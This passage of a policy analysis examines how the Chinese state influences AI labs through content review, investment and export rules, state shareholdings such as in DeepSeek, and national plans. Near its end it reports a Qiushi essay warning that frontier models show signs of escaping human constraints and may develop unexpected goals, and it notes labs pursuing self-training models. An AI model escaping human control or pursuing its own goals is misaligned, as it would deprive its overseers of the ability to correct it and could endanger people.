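Nor do the published tests show everything that officials want. A refusal that looks like self-censorship could be a response to a phone call.

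Labs also leave political limits in the weights they publish abroad, where the rules mostly don't require them, perhaps to save the cost of a second version. Adapting the models sometimes removes these limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a model researchers had trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, although the DeepSeek model had denied that there was evidence of the camps. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official slant.

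### Is shaping the answers already direction?

There is a reasonable case that political content review amounts to state direction. A lab that wants to serve the Chinese public must train its model to handle Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi Jinping in ways the state accepts. The lab might never have chosen to do that work, but it can't refuse and carry on as before. The state has therefore largely decided what a student in Wuhan gets when asking a chatbot about 1989.

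But a rule about a product's features doesn't usually put the state in charge of the company's research, just as carmakers who must fit seat belts still decide which engines to develop. Content review leaves the lab to choose the model's architecture, its training methods and what it should be good at. DeepSeek could focus on reasoning and Alibaba could merge its text and image models into one, regardless of what their models said about Taiwan.

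The seat-belt comparison understates how much political answers matter to users, and political content review could fairly be called state direction of a narrow part of training. It is much weaker evidence that the state directs the labs' frontier work. That evidence would be stronger if officials began withholding filing numbers from models that were not good enough at tasks such as running factories.

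## When does a lab need permission to take foreign money, be sold or export its models?

A Chinese lab needs clearance before a foreign investor gains real influence over it, and in April 2026 officials reportedly told some labs to refuse American money that the government had not approved. The state can also cancel a company's sale to a foreign buyer even after the company has moved abroad, as it did with Meta's purchase of Manus. So far the state has interfered much less with exports. A draft list from October 2026 would require licences for some transfers of AI technology, but foreigners could still use Chinese models online.

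### Foreign investors

The published rules on foreign money are the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that the parties must file for review before the investment goes ahead if the company works in a sensitive field, such as key technologies, and the foreign investor would gain "actual control". An investor has actual control if it owns more than half the shares, or if a smaller stake gives it material influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

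A Californian fund probably wouldn't have to file if it bought 4 percent of Lantern, the invented start-up, without a board seat, but it probably would if it wanted 20 percent and a veto over the choice of chief scientist.

Officials have reportedly gone well beyond these rules. In March 2025, two unnamed people told The Information that potential investors in DeepSeek were being screened in Zhejiang before they could meet the company's leaders in person. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, so the province was controlling who could talk to the company about money. The Measures assign security reviews to a national office led by the NDRC and MOFCOM, so the screening probably rested on guidance rather than on the Measures. Liang may not have minded, since after R1 he had more would-be investors than he could have wanted to meet.

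The limits on American money affect more labs. On 24 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private firms not to accept American capital in funding rounds without explicit approval. One unnamed person said Moonshot, which was considering a stock-market listing, had received this guidance. The start-up StepFun reportedly received it too.

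ByteDance's position is less clear. Reuters first wrote that regulators had told ByteDance about similar restrictions, then corrected this to say that regulators had "decided on" them. The restrictions concerned secondary sales, in which existing shareholders sell their shares to someone else. An uncorrected version, Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*, still circulates, and a month later The Next Web listed ByteDance among the firms that officials had told to refuse American money. Reuters could not immediately verify any of Bloomberg's report.

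If Bloomberg's sources are right, Chinese officials now have approval power over even small American stakes that the published Measures probably don't cover. But American rules already limited such investments. Since January 2025, they have banned some investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). A lab that turned away an American fund in 2026 may therefore have been unable to take the money anyway.

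### How Manus left China

Manus, an agent company rather than a frontier lab, makes software that carries out tasks such as market research and coding for users. Its sale matters to the labs because it is the clearest example of the state stopping a foreign buyer from acquiring a Chinese AI company.

The founder, Xiao Hong, started out in Wuhan and set up Butterfly Effect in Beijing in 2022, according to Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore shell, onshore roots*. A Singapore company with the same name followed around 2023. Engineers in Beijing built the early version of Manus, which launched in March 2025. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, and one of its partners joined the board.

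In the summer of 2025 Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It laid off staff in China as part of the move, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees, none in China, and annualized revenue of more than $100 million. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press estimated at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

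American rules on outbound investment may help explain why companies like Manus leave China. According to Morgan Lewis, investors worried about breaking them press companies with Chinese roots to close their Chinese operations, move their teams and stop serving Chinese customers. These steps reassure American officials, but Chinese officials may see them as a way of taking Chinese technology out of the country.

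### The order to undo the sale

On 8 January 2026 MOFCOM said it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, data and cross-border mergers. It did not accuse anyone of breaking these laws.

In March officials stopped two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) calls this an exit ban, as most of the press did. But according to Chambers, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two executives and advised them not to leave for the time being, which was guidance rather than a formal ban. If the Journal was right, the founders had no written order to challenge. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter.

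On 27 April, the NDRC's security review office issued a one-sentence decision that prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to cancel the deal, as reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The decision did not mention Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) pointed out. Officials gave no reasons, and under Chinese law nobody can appeal such a decision. China had never before publicly used this review mechanism, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026).

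Chambers offers a plausible explanation for why an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one counts as foreign investment in China. The law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly", and officials referred to a "project" instead of naming a company. They seem to have treated the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as the history of a single Chinese business. It is still unknown how strong a company's ties to China must be for this argument to work.

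Officials had other laws available, but none suited their purpose as well as the security review. According to Morgan Lewis, China's export catalogue had no specific entries for large language models or AI agents. Even if it had, export controls don't let officials reverse a change of ownership. Blocking the deal under competition law would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), while the security review required neither.

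The secrecy makes officials' motives hard to judge. Zhou suggests they were worried about technology, data and talent, and wanted to keep a promising company out of an American rival's hands. Morgan Lewis adds that a successful sale would have shown other founders how to get around the review. The concern about other founders probably explains the most, because it gives officials a reason to pursue a company of about 100 people that had already left China. It also fits a Straits Times report that China had investigated whether other AI start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws.

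### How the sale came apart

China had no direct authority over Meta's headquarters in California or Manus's in Singapore. Morgan Lewis argues that China's power to enforce such an order depends on the parties' remaining ties to the country, such as the buyer's business there or the founders' families. Two of Manus's founders were in China and could not leave.

By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). The founders were then seeking $1 billion towards buying the company back. Early investors, including the internet group Tencent and the venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, joined the plan, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they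 had generated since the day of the sale.

That same month China was planning to let the founders travel again, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Xiao told staff that he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had also assured Manus that they would not interfere in its operations once it separated from Meta.

The timing suggests that officials used their control over the founders' travel to get the sale reversed. If so, this is the best example so far of officials using control over one thing to get their way on another. But no one has reported that they also asked for a change in the product.

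Manus became independent again on 1 September, with Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, back in charge, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Caixin's market sources put the buyback price at $2 billion. Tencent was expected to become the largest shareholder without gaining control. The company announced plans that any agent company might make, for agents that fit more deeply into everyday work and act with less prompting.

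Officials therefore decided who could not own Manus, and the people who had run it before returned to running it. Officials may also have influenced who bought it, since the company had explored several arrangements that might satisfy Beijing. According to The Business Times, one was to become a joint venture incorporated in China. By October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described it as a competitor in China again.

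### The June 2026 rules on overseas deals

Officials acted against Manus only after its sale, about six months after it had moved. A new State Council regulation on outbound investment, in force since 1 July 2026, would let them step in earlier.

Work on the regulation began before the Manus sale, though commentators have linked the two. The State Council had put the regulation on its 2025 legislative agenda, and drafting took more than a year, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. The State Council approved the text on 17 April 2026, ten days before the Manus order, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). The Manus case could have affected the final wording, but the official documents don't mention it.

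Article 15 sets up a national security review for investments abroad and for transfers of related assets. The regulation covers individuals as well as companies, so it could apply to a founder who moves a Chinese start-up's assets into a new company in Singapore. Article 13 forbids investors to send controlled technology abroad without permission. Posting engineers overseas, training foreign staff or giving technical advice across a border can all count as sending it abroad.

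If Lantern put 200 million yuan into a Singapore subsidiary without completing the required procedures, the authorities could fine it up to 10 percent of the investment, or 20 million yuan, and fine the executives responsible up to 100,000 yuan each. They could also order Lantern to sell the subsidiary and ban it from investing abroad for one to three years. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Han Kun summarize these penalties. For a start-up that wants to leave China, being forced to sell would be far worse than the fine.

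It is hard to predict how often officials will use the review. Xie and colleagues note that further rules still have to define which deals it covers and who has to file. Article 5 says that investors make their own decisions and bear their own losses. Officials can use the regulation to stop a move abroad, but it doesn't let them choose where a company invests instead.

### Moving back to China

Chinese start-ups often put a holding company abroad, in a place such as the Cayman Islands, so that foreigners can invest more easily. After the Manus order, Moonshot and several other companies were considering reincorporating in mainland China, according to The Next Web. It isn't clear how many have done so.

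Founders who plan to list their companies on a stock exchange have another reason to move them back to China. The securities regulator was tightening its treatment of Chinese companies that list through an offshore parent at about the same time as the Manus decision, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). These founders may therefore move their companies without being ordered to.

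Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, tried to calm these fears by arguing in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad* that the sale was an unusual case. That is partly right, since Chinese labs can still sell their services to foreigners. But founders who hope to sell their whole company to an American buyer have little reason to feel reassured.

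### Which exports would need a licence?

MOFCOM's draft export catalogue of 16 October 2026 would fill the gap officials had faced with Manus. It would add 23 AI items, including some models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry presented the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But AsiaOne reported that the ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

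The draft divides large models into "core" and "important" ones. Labs could not export the technology of core models at all. These include models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times. The ban would also cover agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Important models would go on the restricted list, so a lab would need a licence to transfer them.

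Much depends on how a lab supplies its foreign customers:

| What the lab does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use its model through an app, website or programming interface | No export licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No export licence |
| Releases restricted technology as open source | Simplified licence |
| Runs a restricted model in its own data centre abroad | Simplified licence |
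| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Transfers the technology of a "core" model | Prohibited |

The exemption for public technology doesn't settle whether a lab needs permission to publish a new model, because the weights are not public until the lab releases them. This is presumably why the draft has a simplified licence for open-source releases. Yuyuan Tantian described this licence as automatic, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). An automatic licence would leave officials little room to refuse. But a lab would still have to judge before a release whether its model was "core", and it could be punished for getting this wrong.

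The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the restrictions won't apply until the ministries publish a final list. But export registration began on 16 October. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) summarises an article in which a consultant at Sinolytics said registration applied immediately, even to exports already under way. A trade lawyer quoted in the same article said it also covers some investments and sales of intellectual property.

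On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. News reports overstated this by saying China had approved the two labs' models for global use. People around the world were already using DeepSeek's models, and officials learn of a transfer through registration but can't necessarily refuse it. The labs finished within six days, so the ministry can hardly have tested their models in depth. But export registration could become stricter, as the CAC's filing procedure did after starting as a simple register.

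### What the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, while the draft was still open for comment. Officials had a good opportunity to stop this export, because MOFCOM had reportedly discussed limits on such models that summer and the CAC was reportedly investigating Moonshot. Even so, anyone abroad could download the model.

The announcement about DeepSeek and MiniMax did not mention Moonshot. Moonshot may have registered without publicity, or registration may not have applied to this release. Officials may also have decided not to interfere before the rules were final. Whichever is true, the release is good evidence that officials were not holding back every powerful open model in the autumn of 2026.

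Moonshot's release is weaker evidence about the future. The licence requirement did not yet exist, so the release can't show how officials would use it. A similar release under the final catalogue would be more informative, especially if Moonshot published the weights as soon as the model was ready.

### Do these powers steer research?

In the cases made public, officials used these powers to block deals or control who could make them. They screened DeepSeek's potential investors, told labs to refuse American money and undid Meta's purchase of Manus. There is no documented case of officials approving an investment, a sale or an export in return for a lab changing its research.

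They could do so without the public finding out. The security review lets officials approve a deal with conditions, as long as the conditions remove the risk to national security. A condition that kept source code in China would still be a limit on transfers. Requiring Moonshot to build a model for factories would be direction, though officials would struggle to justify that as a way to make an American investment safer.

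The limits on foreign investment may have a larger effect over time. A lab that can't take American capital has to rely more on Chinese investors, some of them state-owned, and those investors may want something in return. Whether they get it depends on their rights inside the company and how badly the lab needs their money. A lab with plenty of private Chinese funding available could refuse American capital without changing its research.

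The export draft could influence the labs more directly, but perhaps not in the way officials want. A lab could keep its best model off the prohibited list by not training it on sensitive state data, and keep its agents off by not building them for defence or core government work. A lab that values foreign customers more than government contracts would have a reason to avoid government work, or at least to use a separate model for it.

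## What say do state investors and Party branches have inside the labs?

State-linked investors own about 5 percent of DeepSeek, but according to press reports, only one of them, with a 0.39 percent stake, has voting rights. Liang Wenfeng appears to control nearly all the other votes. Zhipu has taken money from several city governments. Most large labs probably have a Party branch. Nobody has shown that a state shareholder or a Party branch has chosen what any of these labs works on.

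### How the state can get inside a private company

The simplest way for the state to gain a say in a lab is to buy ordinary shares. DeepSeek is a limited liability company, and under China's Company Law its shareholders vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles of association provide otherwise. Shareholders with more than half of the votes can elect directors, and those with two-thirds can change the articles or merge the company. A shareholder with 1 percent cannot win a contested vote alone, but can still read and copy the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports.

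A golden share also carries special rights. Suppose a city fund buys 1 percent of Lantern, the invented start-up. If the fund has ordinary shares, it can only complain when Lantern plans to drop its medical model. If it had a veto over changes to the product line, it could stop the plan. If it had the right to name the chief scientist, the city would be directing the lab. The stake is 1 percent in each case, so the fund's power depends on the wording of the articles of association or the investment contract.

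The best-known golden share is at ByteDance. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the director in that seat had power over content and a say over strategy, investment plans and senior executives' pay. A CAC-linked fund also owns 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both stakes are in companies that run media services, which suggests that officials mainly wanted control over what the public sees. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax have no publicly known golden shares.

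A board seat gives a state investor more say than a small shareholding does, even without a veto. The board approves a company's business plans and hires its general manager. On a three-person board, the other two directors can outvote the state's director, who still sees the plans before the company acts on them.

The Company Law also requires companies to support the activities of Party organisations, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three full members work. About 7 percent of China's population belongs to the Party, so if DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees in early 2025 were typical of the country, about nine of them were members.

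A Party branch has much less power in a private company than in a state-owned one. The Party's constitution lets Party committees in state-owned companies discuss and decide major matters. In a private company, the branch is supposed to carry out Party policy, see that the company obeys the law and bring the workers together. A branch at Moonshot would therefore have no formal power to choose the next Kimi model. But Party members must carry out the Party's decisions, so officials could use a branch to pressure an engineer who belongs to it.

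Companies can also give their Party branches a larger role to please officials. After regulators shut down one of ByteDance's apps in 2018, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party-building and hire more content reviewers. That promise was about content rather than technology. The AI labs disclose very little about what their branches do.

### DeepSeek's first round

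DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026, in a round of about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Many people had expected the state's chip-industry fund to lead the round, but Liang himself was the largest backer with around 20 billion yuan, as Jiang reports. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*

Most of DeepSeek's outside investors put their money into Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership that Liang runs, and the partnership bought the shares. These investors also gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner, according to The Information, as relayed by the technology site 智东西.

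The National AI Fund was the only DeepSeek investor reported to have invested directly, kept its votes and accepted no lock-up. The fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, almost all of it from the chip-industry fund, so people who expected chip-fund money in DeepSeek were partly right.

The Fund reportedly paid 1 billion yuan, and the registry figures support this. After the change in July, it held about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and Chengli held about 8.52 percent, according to 科创板日报's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026). Without Liang's 20 billion, the round comes to about 31 billion yuan. If that bought their combined 8.8 percent, DeepSeek was worth about 352 billion yuan and the Fund's 0.28 percent cost about 985 million. 郑 gives the Fund's investment as about 980 million.

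Other valuations change the result only slightly. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) valued DeepSeek at 320 to 350 billion yuan, based on what two listed companies disclosed about their own small stakes. Jiang's source valued it at about 400 billion. Across all these valuations, the Fund's stake would have cost between 0.9 and 1.1 billion yuan.

The calculation leaves out Liang's money because the registry lists Chengli and the Fund as the only recipients of the shares created in July. If he did put in 20 billion yuan, he must have done it some other way, which DeepSeek has not explained.

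### The second round

DeepSeek went back to investors in July. It raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The round reportedly closed at about 105.5 billion yuan, which valued the company at about 615.5 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed either number.

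This time the outside investors joined a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which now holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, supplied 7.65 percent of the partnership's capital. That gives it an indirect stake in DeepSeek of about 1.32 percent, worth about 8.1 billion yuan at the reported valuation.

The same sum works for the other state-linked investors on the list in 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026):

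| Investor | Share of Chengyan | Share of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles linked to CICC, an investment bank | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.60% | 0.28% |
| National AI Fund | Holds its shares directly | 0.39% |
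| Total | | about 5% |

The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions supplied 27 percent of the money in the round, compared with 2 percent in the first round. 智东西 also relayed these figures. The registry data give the same 27 percent, since DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 17.4 percent of the company and the investors in the table bought about 4.7 of those 17.4 percentage points.

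The table probably misses some state money. 证券时报 reports that several state-owned banks have small stakes from the first round through a national green development fund. Some of the private investment firms on the list may also manage money for local governments.

The National AI Fund bought another 0.16 percent in the second round, which would have cost just under 1 billion yuan. Without that purchase, the new shares would have diluted its holding from 0.28 to 0.23 percent. Instead its holding rose to 0.39 percent, so the Fund apparently wanted more than a token stake. But China Mobile has no vote even with a stake more than three times as large.

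### Who votes the partnerships' shares?

Liang controls the partnerships Chengli and Chengyan through a company called Hangzhou Chengce. Chengce is the general partner of both, and Liang owns 99 percent of it, 第一财经 reports. Chengce supplied only 0.0001 percent of Chengyan's capital, but the general partner of a Chinese limited partnership runs the business regardless of how much it has invested. The limited partners, including Tencent and China Mobile, may inspect the partnership's accounts and offer advice but may not manage it.

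After the November change, DeepSeek's shares were split like this:

| Shareholder | Stake | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.70% | Probably Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second round) | 17.27% | Liang, through Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first round) | 7.04% | Liang, through Chengce |
| National AI Fund | 0.39% | The Fund |

Ningbo Cheng'en is a partnership that held shares before any outsider invested. An estimate in 凤凰网 puts Liang's total stake in DeepSeek at 67.42 percent, which implies that he owns about 84 percent of Ningbo Cheng'en. If he also controls its votes, which seems very likely, he can vote 99.6 percent of DeepSeek's shares. The Fund's votes could then never change a result, unless its contract or DeepSeek's articles give it special rights.

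### State money in Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot

Zhipu has relied on local governments much more openly than DeepSeek. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from Hangzhou state funds, 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. Two state-owned companies in Shanghai promised another 1 billion yuan that July. OpenAI, a competitor, counted more than $1.4 billion of state-backed investment in Zhipu by June 2025.

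These investors do seem to have received something in return for their investment. Zhipu announced that the Hangzhou funding would help it serve businesses in Zhejiang and the wider Yangtze delta. City funds usually want jobs, offices and customers for local industry, so they may well affect where a lab does business. That is still much less control than telling it which model to train, and a lab with investors from four or five cities has no single state owner to answer to.

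Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A Hong Kong prospectus has to name every director and the largest shareholders. The exchange also generally requires early investors to give up special rights, such as vetoes or the right to appoint directors, when the company lists. Either lab would therefore find it hard to hide an ordinary golden share in its listed company, though one in a subsidiary would be easier to miss. The prospectus doesn't have to describe what a Party branch does.

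MiniMax protects its founder's control better than Zhipu does. It gave his shares extra votes, so he can sell a large part of the company and keep control. Zhipu listed with one vote per share, so a state investor could in principle gain influence by buying more shares. MiniMax's best-known early backers were private companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and the games developer miHoYo.

Moonshot has disclosed much less. Its most important early investor was Alibaba, which announced in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the company. Later rounds have presumably reduced that share. Alibaba is private but needs many state approvals, so officials could also try to influence Moonshot through Alibaba.

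### Does state money bring control?

State-linked investors supplied about 30 billion yuan over DeepSeek's two funding rounds but got only 0.39 percent of the votes, too few to give them control. They also had little say over the terms. Some investors asked for better conditions in the second round and were told there was nothing to negotiate, according to 科创板日报. DeepSeek gave investors little information about the company and turned at least one away. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to join this kind of partnership, and DeepSeek evidently did not change the structure to let it in.

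Liang could be firm because he had other offers. Private investors put about 77 billion yuan into the second round, so he could have turned down all the state money and still far exceeded DeepSeek's first target of 50 billion. But he would have fallen well short of the 105.5 billion he finally raised, and another large sum might have been harder to find because American money was mostly closed off to Chinese labs.

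The state investors don't seem to have chosen DeepSeek's managers either. Yan Wentao, who started as chief financial officer in September, came from the private investment firm Hillhouse. DeepSeek's legal representative, the person with authority to sign for the company, is Pei Tian, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. Chinese companies have to register their directors, and coverage of the November change mentions no new director from the Fund. This is weak evidence that the Fund has no board seat, because reporters focused mostly on who had paid what.

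The best reply is that the Fund did not need to win votes to influence DeepSeek. An investor that wanted only a financial return could have joined the partnership, as China Mobile did. The Fund holds its own shares instead, either because it insisted on them or because DeepSeek offered them. Being a direct shareholder gives it a legal right, which the partnership's investors lack, to see board resolutions and financial reports. It also gives the Fund's managers an ordinary reason to call Liang and ask about his plans. If they suggested that DeepSeek should work more with Chinese factories, he would find it awkward to treat them like any other small investor.

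This advantage is real but smaller than it seems, because officials could already call Liang to meetings, inspect his chatbot and decide whether his engineers may travel. They might learn from a board resolution that DeepSeek had approved a large purchase of computers, but probably not what its researchers had learned from a failed training run. The shareholding makes it easier for officials to ask for things regularly and politely, but the pressure to comply would still come from the state's other powers.

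Liang's control of the votes doesn't prove that he is independent of the state, either. It protects DeepSeek from investors who want quick profits and would stop a state fund from outvoting him, but it doesn't protect him if officials persuade or frighten him personally. A founder with a divided board can tell officials that his directors or investors would never agree to a request. Liang can't easily use that excuse, because everyone knows he decides.

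The state's stake may also help DeepSeek. The Fund's managers would be embarrassed if another agency ruined a company in which they had just invested 2 billion yuan, so they have some reason to defend it inside the government. It is unclear how much influence they would have in a dispute with a body like the CAC.

### What DeepSeek has not disclosed

The most important missing document is the agreement between DeepSeek and the National AI Fund. It could contain a veto over a sale of the company, a right to regular reports or a board observer seat. DeepSeek has not published its articles of association either, so outsiders cannot check whether votes are proportional to stakes. It is also unclear whether the five-year lock-up applies to the second round, and whether the Fund's new shares carry the same votes as its old ones.

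A stock-market listing could answer several of these questions. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. According to 第一财经, it plans to file its prospectus around the end of 2026 and list in 2027. DeepSeek would have to name its directors and describe any special shareholder rights in the prospectus. The listing would also need approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, which would give the state a new approval power over DeepSeek's funding.

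## Does the state choose what the labs build or which chips they use?

There is no documented case of a Chinese state body setting a private lab's research goal. Officials have pushed much harder on chips. In 2025 they reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on processors from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. They later blocked some purchases from Nvidia, the American company whose chips most labs prefer. The *China Bulletin* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise says that China's leaders had pressed labs to use domestic hardware but had not yet put the same pressure on how labs train their models.

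### What the national plans ask for

The "AI+" policy of August 2025, which the premier has urged on AI founders, mostly aims to get people and companies to use AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to adopt AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It doesn't explain how officials will measure adoption. It lists six fields for adoption, from science and industry to public governance, and a lab could help in most of them with a model well behind the frontier.

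The State Council's policy devotes one of its eight paragraphs on supporting measures to models. That paragraph backs research on new model architectures and more efficient training, but does not name a lab or set a capability target. The South China Morning Post observed that the policy does not go as far as pursuing artificial general intelligence, though it thought the policy's attention to basic capabilities showed larger ambitions.

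The *15th Five Year Plan* for 2026–2030, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, deals more directly with frontier research. It lists AI first among frontier technologies, in an entry that covers high-performance AI chips, new model designs and interpretability (research into why a model gives the answers it does). Another chapter encourages work on agents and robots, as well as "exploring pathways towards general AI".

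That phrase is the first explicit mention of general AI in a major national policy document, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Trivium thinks the word "exploring" may mean that Beijing doubts that building ever larger models is the only route to general AI, or that it doesn't want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. Neither reading would make the phrase an order to build general AI.

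How little the plan demanded struck other readers. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 smartest models on one index. The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance* compares the approach to China's support for electric vehicles, which aimed to put the technology into use on a huge scale.

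The plan also promises companies the main role in deciding what to research and how to pay for it. Firms that lead national projects are supposed to get more freedom to choose their technical approach. Officials can ignore these promises, but planners would have had little reason to make them if they wanted to run the labs' research.

### How a plan reaches a lab

The State Council addressed the "AI+" policy to provincial governments and ministries, with the NDRC coordinating. Ministries then write plans for their own sectors, and cities write local versions. Officials offer money, computing power or customers to companies that fit these plans, so labs usually encounter the policy as support they can apply for.

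One of the ministries' plans, "AI + Manufacturing", is more specific. In CSET's translation, it aims for three to five general-purpose large models to be in deep use across manufacturing by 2027, and it calls for officials to select 1,000 benchmark companies. The plan doesn't name the models, so someone would presumably have to decide which ones count. A ministry that picked Qwen and DeepSeek would give two existing models an advantage in the market, but it wouldn't be telling Alibaba what to train next.

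Under the five-year plan, the state also offers prizes, payment after success and open competitions in which teams bid to solve a problem it has chosen. Labs decide whether to take part.

As written, neither national plan requires a private lab to report or do anything, so neither reaches even the lowest level of the scale. Both only encourage private labs, though ministries and state-owned companies have to carry them out.

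### Who wanted general AI first?

Liang Wenfeng named general AI as DeepSeek's goal in July 2024, so he can't have taken the idea from a plan published in March 2026.

Planners may well have been following the labs. Trivium points out that the plan includes AI agents, which had become popular only a few months before it appeared. Some labs have since gone further than the plan's cautious wording. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea".

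When a lab and the state want the same thing, an outsider can't tell who is leading, so their disagreements are more useful evidence. Officials keep emphasizing factories, but Liang's plans barely involve them, which would be odd if the state were choosing DeepSeek's goals.

### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

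The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay about international governance. Most of the rest concerns deepfakes, cyberattacks, weak international rules and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan recommends monitoring, early warning, emergency response and firm red lines, along with reasonable room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan doesn't name a lab or ask anyone to slow down.

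Much of this had already appeared in official texts. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July, quotes an earlier official text with almost the same list of remedies and the same demand that AI always stay under human control. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the new version of the national AI safety framework from that month also warned that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

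No public instruction to the labs had followed by early December. On 27 November Qiushi's website ran two shorter pieces taken from the essay, one repeating the warning and the other the remedies. Neither contains an order. Three weeks is a short time for a Chinese ministry to act, and officials could have spoken to the labs privately. Zhipu would be an obvious lab to start with, since a model that trains itself is close to what the essay warns about.

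Another part of the government may issue a rule. In early November, before the essay, officials said they were preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, but they gave no date or finished text, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Like a general AI law, binding development standards could extend the state's powers to research it has so far mostly left alone.

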